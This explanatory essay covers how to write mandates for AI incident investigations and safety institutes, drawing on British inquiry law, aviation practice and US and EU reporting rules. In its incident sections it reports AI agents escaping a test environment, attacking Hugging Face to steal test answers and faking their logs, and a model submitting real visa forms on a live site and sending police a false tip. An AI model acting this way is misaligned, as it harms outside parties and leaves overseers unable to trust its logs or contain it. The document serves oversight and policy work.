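# Writing mandates for AI incident investigations and AI safety institutes

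## What a mandate is and what it controls

A mandate is the text that sets a body's task, limits and powers. Governments write mandates for public inquiries and accident investigators, and since 2023 several have written them for AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. Companies also write them when they let outsiders investigate an internal incident. Many mandates are very short. Sir Brian Bender, a senior civil servant, told a House of Commons committee that the chair of the British inquiry into BSE ("mad cow disease") had worked quite happily from three and a half lines (Public Administration Select Committee, 2005). Even a mandate that short can determine what investigators may ask, whom they may ask, and when they have finished.

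Terms of reference are the mandate of a single inquiry, review or investigation, and a charter is the mandate of a standing body. The commissioner is the minister, legislature, agency or company that sets up the body and writes its mandate. Scope covers which events, dates, organisations and systems the mandate lets investigators examine, and how far back along the chain of causes they may go. Failures of AI systems raise all the old drafting problems and add another, because most of the evidence tends to be on the servers of the company under investigation.

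### Four kinds of body

The public inquiry is the most familiar. A government sets one up after a disaster or scandal, and it closes once its chair has taken evidence and reported. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005* (2005), the main British statute on the subject, a minister may hold an inquiry when events have caused, or could cause, public concern. An inquiry under such an act is called a statutory inquiry, and its chair can compel witnesses to give evidence. The House of Commons Library's *Statutory public inquiries* (2022) lists this power first among the advantages. Ministers can also hold inquiries outside the act, and specialists disagree about how much that changes. In the Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Emma Ireton, who studies inquiry law at Nottingham Trent University, saw little difference beyond compulsion, evidence on oath and the presumption of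 public hearings. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), the barrister Jason Beer thought the choice made "a very significant difference" to an inquiry's length and cost.

The minister writes a statutory inquiry's terms after consulting the chair, and only the minister can change them. Beer, who had worked inside several inquiries, said that in practice the terms are usually already settled when the chair receives them. Some chairs have more say. According to the *Terms of Reference FAQs* of the Lampard Inquiry into deaths among mental health patients in Essex, the chair drew on 61 consultation responses before proposing terms to the minister, who published the final version in April 2024.

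A standing accident investigator is a permanent body with a charter, usually in statute. An example is the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, which operates under a law written by Congress. These bodies carry out safety investigations, which aim only to prevent a recurrence and do not assign blame or liability. Because the charter already covers the next crash, nobody has to negotiate a new mandate after it happens. A politician who dislikes the direction of one investigation also cannot rewrite its terms without changing the law for every investigation.

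A company can also agree to an investigation by contract. In July 2026, for instance, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed on seven questions with OpenAI before investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The party that commissions such an investigation may also be its subject and hold the evidence. Both sides write the mandate and must consent to any change, but the company has more bargaining power because it can refuse access, and the investigators can do little in response except walk away or make the refusal public.

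An AI safety institute is a government body that tests models, often before release and often with the cooperation of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Unlike the other three, it does not centre on an accident. Its charter may be a statute, a policy paper or a ministerial announcement. If it is not a statute, the government of the day can change it with another announcement. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

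### Scope as a legal limit

The terms of reference of a British statutory inquiry limit its legal power; they are not just a statement of intent that the chair can interpret generously. Section 5 of the Inquiries Act 2005 defines them as: the matters to which the inquiry relates; any particular matters on which the panel must determine the facts; whether the panel is to make recommendations; and anything else about the inquiry's scope that the minister specifies. The section then provides that the panel's functions "are exercisable only within the inquiry's terms of reference". In the official revised text of January 2024, section 5 is unchanged from the version Parliament passed in 2005.

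Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the terms of reference limit both what the chair can demand and what the minister must pay for. Section 21 lets the chair demand documents that relate to "a matter in question at the inquiry", so a demand for papers on some other matter has no legal force. The section also lets the chair demand "any other thing" for inspection or testing. This power doesn't repeat the words "a matter in question", but it is still a function under the Act, so section 5 confines it to the terms of reference. Under section 39, a minister who believes that a panel has gone outside its terms of reference can give the chair notice, certify which matters fall outside them, and decline to pay for work on those matters from that date.

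Section 2 adds a limit that no minister can remove when drafting a mandate. A panel "is not to rule on, and has no power to determine," anyone's civil or criminal liability. But it need not hold back from a finding of fact, even if readers will infer liability from it. A panel looking into an AI failure could therefore find that an engineer switched off a monitoring system and that a manager knew, but a court would have to decide whether either of them was negligent in law.

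How tightly the terms bind an inquiry depends a good deal on their wording and on the chair. Bender said that Lord Phillips, who chaired the BSE inquiry, had explored whatever seemed appropriate. Sir Alan Budd read his terms much more strictly in his 2004 inquiry into the Home Office's handling of a visa application. The announcement gave the central allegation, that a minister had misused his office, as background and then set out a specific question. Budd told the Public Administration Select Committee that he did not regard himself as bound by the background and confined himself to the question. If drafters put their main concern only in the background, an inquiry may therefore answer the question without addressing that concern.

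Sir Michael Bichard, who chaired the inquiry into the Soham murders, told the committee that a chair who neglects the terms of reference at the start "will regret it hugely" when the inquiry reaches conclusions that the terms exclude and lawyers threaten judicial review. The committee recommended that chairs should be able to negotiate the precise terms before accepting the job.

### The parts of a mandate

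Section 5 leaves most choices to the drafter. The government's explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* mention that a minister might also set a reporting date or a level of urgency, and that terms of reference vary a lot in detail, with those for the Victoria Climbié and Shipman inquiries being fuller than those for the Bloody Sunday inquiry. A complete mandate for an investigation has roughly the following parts.

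| Part | What it settles | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the commissioner wants the work done | Families, lawyers and officials each press a different aim, and the chair has no ground for refusing any of them. |
| Trigger | The event or condition that starts the work | The commissioner can wait until public attention has moved on. |
| Questions | What the investigators must answer | The report narrates events at length and nobody can tell whether it has done its job. |
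| Period | The first and last dates in scope | Investigators begin on the day of the failure and miss the decisions that led to it, or go back for years with nowhere to stop. |
| Organisations covered | Whose conduct is in scope | A supplier or regulator that held half the controls declines to answer. |
| Exclusions | What the investigators will leave alone | Readers take silence on a subject for a clean bill of health. |
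| Powers | How investigators get evidence | They see only what the investigated party chooses to hand over. |
| Independence | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the investigators | Outsiders disbelieve any finding that favours the commissioner, even a correct one. |
| Timetable | Dates for interim and final reports | The report arrives after the system and the staff have changed. |
| Publication | Who publishes, and what they may withhold | The party with most to lose decides what the public reads. |
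| Follow-up | Who must respond to recommendations, and by when | Recommendations lapse because nobody has to account for them. |
| Amendment | Who may change the mandate, and how | Evidence points outside the terms and investigators must ignore it or risk a challenge. |

These parts need not all be in one document. A British minister can leave several out of the terms because the Act already supplies them: powers in section 21, rules against interested panel members in section 9, publication in full (with exceptions) in section 25, and a power to amend the terms in section 5. However, Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a research organisation, pointed out to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the Act makes no provision for implementing recommendations, which are not binding.

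An investigation set up by contract has no statute to fill gaps in the agreement, so its mandate needs more detail than that of a statutory investigation. A safety institute's charter needs most of the same parts, but some must be adapted. For example, "period" becomes how often the institute tests, and "organisations covered" becomes which developers and models it covers.

### Why the wording matters early

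The most urgent reason is to preserve evidence. Section 35 of the Act makes it an offence to destroy or conceal a document that the panel would be likely to want, but only "during the course of an inquiry", which begins on a setting-up date that the minister specifies. The minister must set out the terms before that date. Deleting a log file in the weeks between the accident and the setting-up date is therefore not an offence under section 35, though other laws might cover it. The Act defines a document as information recorded in any form, which includes server logs and transcripts of what an AI agent did. But the offence requires intention, so a routine deletion that nobody thought to stop would probably not count. If the terms name the system and the dates, a records team at least knows what to keep.

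The wording also determines who must provide evidence. A chair can send notices to anyone who holds relevant material, and relevance depends on the matters listed in the terms of reference. If those matters cover only the conduct of the hospital that used a diagnostic model, the company that trained the model can reasonably argue that it need not hand over its test results.

Under section 24, the chair's report must set out the facts the panel has determined, along with any recommendations required by the terms of reference. It may also include anything else the panel considers relevant to those terms, including recommendations the terms did not require.

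These are reasons to take some care before the text is final, but people with experience of inquiries differ on how much. During the passage of the Act, the minister Chris Leslie argued against a duty to consult more widely, saying that ministers would generally do so anyway to get terms that were "workable and supported at the outset" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 5*, 2005). Beer wanted a cooling-off period between naming the chair and settling the terms, so that the chair could read some of the core material first. He was unconvinced by public consultation, which he thought had caused delay and frustration in the Grenfell Tower inquiry without producing better terms. Norris thought limited consultation with affected families had worked reasonably well for the Paterson inquiry. For AI incidents, Beer's cooling-off period looks worth having, provided that somebody secures the logs first.

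### Immediate cause, root cause and the drafter's dilemma

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to clear out old files, and the agent deletes a live customer database. An investigator could quickly establish that the deletion command was the immediate cause, but that finding would be nearly useless because the next agent could do the same thing. The command worked because the agent's account had permission to delete live data. Before that, a manager may have dropped the approval step to save time, and a developer may have written tests that never covered the case.

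A root cause is a condition of this second sort. It lies behind the immediate failure, often in design, management or oversight, and would produce similar failures if left alone. With AI systems it may also lie in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, in calling for deeper investigation of the most serious incidents, put the agents' underlying "motives" among the central questions. The search for causes has no natural end, because an investigator can always ask what lay behind the last cause found. Somebody has to choose where to stop, and the commissioner has often already done so when drafting the scope, sometimes without noticing.

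If the drafter sets narrow terms, an inquiry can miss the causes that matter, but if the terms are wide, it may never finish. The first inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, shows the risk of narrow terms. Ministers asked Lord Laming to examine the safeguards on what family doctors do with their patients, but many people wanted an inquiry into the conduct of every agency involved from the start of Shipman's career. Victims' families went to court over the decision to hold the inquiry in private and won, and ministers had to start again with a much wider inquiry.

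Ireton told the Statutory Inquiries Committee that participants and the public generally want broader terms of reference, but that these make an inquiry slower and more expensive and delay its recommendations. Beer once listed nineteen subjects that an inquiry into the coronavirus pandemic might cover, from school closures to the use of statistics, and said the list went on.

Alastair Stark, who studies inquiries at the University of Queensland, would keep the terms broad and let the chair narrow them as the work proceeds. Norris would choose narrow terms for a quick inquiry meant to learn lessons, and broad ones if the commissioner wants the full truth and accepts the wait. Under Stark's approach, the chair has the hard job of telling people with a real grievance that the inquiry has dropped their question. Under Norris's, the commissioner has to decide what the inquiry is for before anyone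 knows what it will find. Under section 14 of the Act, an inquiry ends when the chair, after delivering the report, notifies the minister that it has fulfilled its terms. If the terms include a question that no one can answer, the inquiry will stay open until the minister closes it.

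## Deciding which AI incidents to investigate and for what purpose

A mandate should begin by stating the investigation's purpose, because most of its other clauses depend on it. Ireton (2025), in *Forensic, Policy, and Truth-Telling Inquiries and UK Public Inquiry Reform*, argues that British ministers rarely state an inquiry's primary purpose clearly enough, either in the terms of reference or in the announcement, and that inquiries take longer, cost more and lose public trust as a result. She proposes that the minister choose one of three purposes at the outset and fit the terms, budget and deadline to it.

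### Forensic, policy and truth-telling inquiries

A forensic inquiry examines a past disaster or scandal in detail to expose failures, give a view on who was culpable and recommend ways to prevent a recurrence. Ireton's examples are the Bloody Sunday and Undercover Policing inquiries. A policy inquiry, such as the Leveson inquiry into the press, is mainly about future rules, and gets more of its facts from expert reports, statistics and public submissions than from questioning witnesses. A truth-telling inquiry takes testimony from people who suffered harm and puts it on an authoritative public record, as Ireland's inquiry into its mother and baby homes did.

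Most inquiries mix these purposes. Ireton wants ministers to name the main one because it affects many other choices. A judge may suit a forensic inquiry, but a policy inquiry may do better under someone who knows the subject. Forensic work also tends to involve more lawyers and preliminary hearings. She thinks many arguments about whether an inquiry should be statutory are really about whether it should be forensic. Australia already distinguishes between the three types, but Britain does not.

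Suppose a chatbot has encouraged self-harm in dozens of teenagers. A forensic inquiry would obtain the conversation logs and the company's internal warnings, and establish who saw them and when. A policy inquiry would work out which age checks and tests the law should require of every such product, and could finish without establishing what happened in any one conversation. Parents who expected the first and got the second would have good reason to feel cheated. For this reason, Ireton advises ministers to avoid promises such as "leaving no stone unturned".

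A commissioner can give an inquiry a second purpose without changing its main one. The Post Office Horizon inquiry examined how faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of people who ran post offices. Alongside its formal hearings, it ran a forum called In Your Own Words, where those people could describe what had happened to them. An inquiry into an AI system that had wrongly refused thousands of benefit claims could do the same. When the harm is to a company's server, such a forum is much less useful, and the commissioner mostly chooses between forensic and policy work.

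### Prevention as the sole aim

Ireton's forensic type includes views on culpability, which aviation investigators no longer offer. Annex 13 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets the rules for accident investigations and makes prevention their sole objective. States also keep the safety investigation separate from any court case or disciplinary proceeding about the same crash.

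The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works similarly. Congress directs it to establish the facts, circumstances and "probable cause" of an accident. The word "probable" lets the Board publish its best explanation without proving it to a court's standard. The Board cannot fine or prosecute anyone. Federal law bars litigants from using its accident reports in a civil suit for damages, although they can use factual material its staff gathered.

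"Probable cause" is a risky phrase to copy into an AI mandate. A short statement of cause tends to name whoever made the last mistake, and readers easily mistake it for a verdict. Under Annex 13, investigators report causes and contributing factors, which makes it easier to include earlier failures, such as a test that a developer skipped months before the incident.

### Candour and accountability

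Investigators give up assigning blame so that people will tell them what happened. If an engineer switched off a monitoring system, she is probably the best source on why. But if a prosecutor can use what she tells the investigators, her lawyer will advise her to say very little. Companies have the same incentive to withhold information. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but they could help a plaintiff or a regulator just as much.

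Investigators of AI incidents need candid accounts from the people involved, even though much of what an agent does is logged. Logs are not always reliable. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to METR's findings as reported by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Even a perfect log of an agent's actions would not show why a manager approved the test or whether anyone had objected.

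This protection weakens accountability. A bereaved family may be dissatisfied with a report that avoids the question of fault, and a company that expects no penalty may have less reason to spend money on prevention. The usual response is to have separate bodies work in parallel, one on prevention and others on liability. Ireton takes this view of public inquiries, saying that they complement other accountability processes but do not replicate them. She disagrees with a House of Lords committee that in 2024 gave inquiries the job of ensuring accountability by identifying those responsible. Under American aviation law, the FBI takes over the lead from the NTSB if a crash appears to be an intentional crime.

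After the Hugging Face breach, separate investigations ran in parallel, though nobody had planned it that way. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated by agreement with OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation and later subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November 2026 Bonta sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards at OpenAI had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess those safeguards. Whether the safeguards were adequate is the question that matters most for prevention, and it has therefore been left to the state's legal action, where OpenAI has the most reason to be guarded.

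Separate bodies don't solve the problem if one passes everything it learns to the other. Under Annex 13, investigators generally keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of other proceedings, unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations. No statute protects METR's interviews in this way. The state laws on incident reports, discussed below, tend to favor passing information on. In New York, for example, the office that receives a report must consider sending it to the attorney general.

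A reasonable compromise for an AI safety investigation would be to protect interviews and the investigators' own analysis, but leave logs, test results and emails available to any court that could otherwise have demanded them. A company then couldn't shield an embarrassing document by giving it to the safety investigators. The purpose clause should state what is protected and what is not, so that witnesses know before they speak how their statements can be used.

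### Harm, near misses and model behaviour

The purpose of an investigation also affects what triggers it. A commissioner interested in liability will usually wait for harm, because there is little liability without it. For prevention, a failure that hurt nobody can be as informative as an accident.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused real-world harm or could have done so, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. In practice, a drafter can base a threshold for investigation on three things.

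Harm is the easiest threshold to check. Investigators can count deaths and estimate losses, and the company cannot easily deny that something happened. But a harm threshold triggers an investigation only after harm has occurred, and it may exclude a serious loss of control that happened to cause no harm.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Identifying one requires judging what could have happened, and often only the company will have enough information to do so. In aviation, Annex 13 defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident and lists examples, such as a near collision or a fire in the cabin. AI has no comparable list yet, partly because there are so few well-studied accidents to use in judging how close a near miss came to causing serious harm.

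A behaviour threshold depends on what the model did, regardless of the result. It might cover any agent that leaves its test environment without permission, or that alters a log its operator relies on. Investigators don't have to judge how much worse the outcome could have been, and two engineers reading the same transcript should usually agree on whether the threshold was met. The drawback is the number of incidents, since agents can break small rules many times a day. The threshold also depends on what the operator had authorised, so a company that gives its agents vague instructions would have fewer incidents to report.

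### The legal tests in late 2026

California's law on the largest AI models, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its text, which is available as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". That means one of four things:

- someone gains access to, changes or removes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury;
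- harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The first three kinds of incident therefore require harm, while the fourth depends on both the model's behaviour and the risk. Late amendments had narrowed certain categories to events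 that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025.

New York adopted the same four-part definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a law that includes incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

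The EU AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident differently, with no minimum of 50 people. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's accompanying code of practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply, adds a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

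| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; the same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the kind of harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
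| What follows | The office reviews the report and publishes anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027 | The office reviews the report and publishes similar information from 2028, with any recommended changes to the law | The developer sends updates and a final report, with its own analysis of the root cause |

None of the three laws requires an outside investigation, so a drafter who relies on them for a trigger would still have to write the clause that requires a report to be followed by an investigation.

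### The Hugging Face breach under these tests

OpenAI's agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test in June and July 2026 when they exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers to steal the test answers. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

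The reason is clear for three of the four kinds of incident. The agents carried out a cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, but nobody died or was injured, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth, deception, is less clear. The agents faked log entries, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. They were in an evaluation at the time, but SB 53 excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test of whether agents will deceive their developer. SB 53 also requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a lawyer could argue that hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company meet that requirement. The state evidently took a narrower view before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August.

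A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair, but the attackers in this incident were the company's own models, which is surely closer to what the legislature had in mind than an ordinary break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have been covered by SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

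Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". But the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face breach, has no scheduled review. A drafter can avoid this by putting the incident definition first among the clauses that a review must cover.

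The event did not reach California's threshold. OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe, but GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Zaheed Kara, September 2026) points out that the EU rules require neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

### GovAI's recommendations and the objections to them

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes seven recommendations for the state and EU regimes. Three concern which events should be reported or investigated. It recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, that it also include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, and that sufficiently serious incidents and near misses lead to independent investigations. The other four are more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent, rules on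 what data developers must preserve, trial "safe harbour" arrangements to reward candid early reports, and a duty to plan fixes, with someone checking that the developer makes them and that other companies hear about the lessons.

Including training and evaluation corrects an assumption, common only a year earlier, that incident reporting should begin at deployment. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) drew on nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences to argue for compulsory AI incident reporting, but only after deployment. SB 53's legislative findings also describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", although the law's reporting duty does extend to internal use. The Hugging Face agents broke out during a company test, so a mandate that began at release would not have covered them.

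The most practical objection is that if developers must report every time a filter stops an agent from doing something forbidden, a small state office will receive far more reports than it can read and may miss the serious cases. Aviation avoids this by separating the channels. Operators must report accidents and serious incidents to the NTSB immediately, while pilots and controllers send about 100,000 reports of lesser events a year to a voluntary, confidential system. NASA runs that system because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalise them. If they report promptly, the regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and lists both choices among those an AI incident reporting system would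 have to settle: whether reports go to a regulator or another agency, and whether reporting is mandatory above a threshold or voluntary.

An AI regime could similarly use two thresholds. The reporting threshold would be low and would depend on behaviour. Companies would report each case of an agent getting past a control, and periodically summarise the attempts that a control blocked. The investigation threshold would be higher and would depend on what could plausibly have happened next, which someone other than the company should judge.

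Limited resources are a stronger objection to investigating incidents than to requiring reports of them. The state laws cover only models above a very high computing threshold, and New York will charge large developers a share of its office's costs. Independent investigations are much harder to staff because they need people who can read agents' transcripts and training records, and few of them work outside the companies. If the threshold for investigation were low enough to cover dozens of events a year, there probably wouldn't be enough investigators. This is a good reason to start with a high threshold and lower it as more people learn the work, but it doesn't justify having no investigations.

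Companies can also object that a full report may reveal trade secrets or show attackers where defences are weak. California and New York address this by exempting incident reports from their public records laws and publishing only anonymised, aggregated information. But there are so few frontier developers that even a heavily disguised account of agents attacking a model-hosting company would point to OpenAI, and an account vague enough to protect the company might be useless to its competitors' engineers. It may be better to circulate the technical lesson quickly and in detail among developers, under a duty of confidence, and to publish a fuller account once the weakness is fixed.

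### The visa applications and the federal process

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed an incident involving a model under test that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one visa application was submitted this way in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, the department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised or hacked any of the department's systems.

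This incident falls well short of California's test. It caused no injury or large loss, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive Anthropic. It doesn't meet New York's definition either, and it is hard to fit into the EU's list. It might not even meet a near-miss threshold, because twenty incomplete forms were never likely to do serious harm. It clearly meets only a behaviour threshold, because the operator had confined the model to a practice site and the model acted on a real one. An investigator interested in prevention would want to know about that, since a model that switches to the live system because a practice page is broken could do the same when the task is a bank transfer.

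The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for AI, responded quickly, announcing that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. The task force called this process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues noted that its statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing the reporting process.

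The next day, three federal agencies (the National Security Agency, the standards institute NIST and the cyber-defence agency CISA) published voluntary guidance. Hoefer explains that its central term is the "control incident", in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines the limits its operator has set. This is a behaviour threshold, so an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the guidance does not treat the result as primarily a control incident. It has a separate category, the control near miss, for events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The guidance also covers training and evaluation, so as written it is close to what GovAI had recommended a month earlier.

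Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows why the start of a deadline matters as much as its length. In July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. A deadline that ran from discovery, as California's does, would have affected only the days between detection and notification. To shorten the time before detection, a mandate would have to require developers to search their agents' records at set intervals.

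The federal process has not yet dealt with the conflict between candour and liability. The task force's statement told companies to report immediately and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, but it offered no protection to companies that came forward early. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself. The next company's lawyers will be able to cite California's suit against OpenAI when they advise on how much to put in writing, and Michael's process will have to give them some reason to write more.

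## Setting the scope wide enough to reach root causes

To prevent a recurrence, investigators must be able to examine the conditions that would cause one. A badly drafted scope can stop them in five ways: it may cover too short a period, too few organisations or too few systems, it may let them establish what happened but not the underlying causes, or it may exclude a subject outright. In 1966 a royal commission under Lord Justice Salmon advised British ministers to draw terms of reference "as precisely as possible", though not so narrowly that they hampered the inquiry. As the Public Administration Select Committee recalled in 2005, Salmon also wanted each inquiry to explain early on how it interpreted its terms, and accepted that this interpretation might have to change as facts emerged. This is good advice because the signs that a scope is too narrow usually appear well before the final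 report.

### Dates and organisations at Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and early 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands suffered serious neglect. Some lay for hours in soiled sheets, and staff left meals where patients could not reach them. The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated the quality of hospitals, published a highly critical report in March 2009, and two government reviews followed. In July the health secretary, Andy Burnham, appointed the barrister Robert Francis to chair an independent inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital.

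*Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010) includes its terms of reference in full. They required Francis to investigate any individual case of care between 2005 and 2008 that caused concern, and then to consider whether the earlier reviews had missed any lessons and what the hospital's new management should do about them.

The period under review was too short at both ends. It originally ended in 2008, but the trust's chair and chief executive did not leave until just before the regulator's report came out. Two months into the inquiry, Burnham moved the end date to March 2009. The start date did not change, although Francis concluded that the deficiencies in staffing and governance had begun earlier. Many of the problems that the trust's chair found on arriving in 2004 were still there five years later.

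Investigators can tell that the period they are examining starts too late when witness after witness explains a decision by pointing to an earlier one that is out of scope, or when the "background" chapter of the draft report explains more than the findings do. The problem is worst when the period begins with the failure itself. *When Things Go Wrong*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, describes an inquiry that was confined to the aftermath of an event. A lawyer for the families called the loss of the "how and why" a "bitter pill". An AI incident investigation would have the same problem if its period began when the agent first misbehaved, because the developer would already have trained, tested and approved the agent by then.

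The limit on organisations did more damage. Several outside bodies should have noticed that the hospital was failing. Instead, the Healthcare Commission rated the trust "good to fair" in October 2007, and four months later Monitor, another regulator, made it a foundation trust. Relatives of patients wanted to know how this had happened, but Burnham refused to add the regulators or the local health authorities to the terms. In May 2009, before Burnham became health secretary, the health minister Ben Bradshaw had told the Commons that he had heard no criticism of the Healthcare Commission's investigation. But a good investigation in 2008 did not explain why the Commission had noticed so little before then.

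In this case the fault was obvious during the investigation. Francis wrote that people had urged him to investigate the outside agencies, but his terms did not permit it. He nonetheless received "a considerable body of opinion" about them. If submissions keep naming a body that the investigators cannot question, the mandate covers too few organisations. Francis summarised the opinions and recommended an independent examination of those agencies. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Responding to Covid-19 and the Coronavirus Act 2020* (2020), he said he had "pushed the envelope" by pointing out that the answers lay outside Stafford, and that he was surprised when the government agreed.

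Francis also chaired the new inquiry. Its terms, in the Department of Health's *Inquiry into the Operation of the Commissioning, Supervisory and Regulatory Bodies*, directed him "to examine why problems at the Trust were not identified sooner". They named the department itself, Monitor, the Care Quality Commission, the local coroner and others, and stated that the list was not exhaustive. A footnote added predecessor bodies to the list. Without it, the inquiry might not have covered the Healthcare Commission, which the Care Quality Commission had replaced.

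Francis took evidence from more than 250 witnesses and made 290 recommendations in February 2013. In *Press Statement*, he said that patients had been let down by "a system which ignored the warning signs" and put cost control ahead of their safety. His earlier terms of reference had let him reach such conclusions about the hospital's board, but not about the bodies supervising it.

### How far back Lord Hutton went

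David Kelly, a British government weapons expert, died in July 2003 during a dispute over a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The dossier claimed that Iraq could deploy weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes, and a BBC journalist who had met Kelly reported that the government probably knew this was wrong. The government asked Lord Hutton, a senior judge, "urgently to conduct an investigation into the circumstances surrounding the death of Dr Kelly".

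The word "circumstances" has no obvious limit, so Hutton had to set one. Hutton (2004) explained in *Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Death of Dr David Kelly* that he would consider earlier events only if they might have affected Kelly's state of mind or influenced other people whose actions affected him. This scope included the allegation that the government had knowingly used a false claim. He left out the reliability of the intelligence, which he considered "a separate issue", and the difference between battlefield weapons and long-range missiles. He could therefore decide whether ministers and officials had been honest, but not whether what they believed was true.

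A typical sign that terms do not go deep enough is that investigators can establish that someone relied on a piece of information but cannot ask whether it was any good. In an AI case, they might find that managers honestly trusted a safety test but have no authority to examine it. Some politicians noticed this problem in Hutton's terms at the start. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, argued that nobody could consider Kelly's conversation with the journalist without considering what it was about, according to The Irish Times' *Blair resists call to widen Kelly death inquiry*.

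Whether the terms failed depends on what they were for. An inquiry into Kelly's death could reasonably leave out the accuracy of the intelligence, which does little to explain why he died. But the public was also concerned about the war, and Waugh (2004) criticised the terms on this ground in *How a judge's narrow remit allowed Government off hook on vital issue*. The wording was only partly to blame. Lord Falconer, the minister who appointed Hutton, told the Public Administration Select Committee that he would readily have agreed to different terms if Hutton had said he needed them. Hutton told the same committee that public debate about the terms would only have increased public concern and might have drawn him in.

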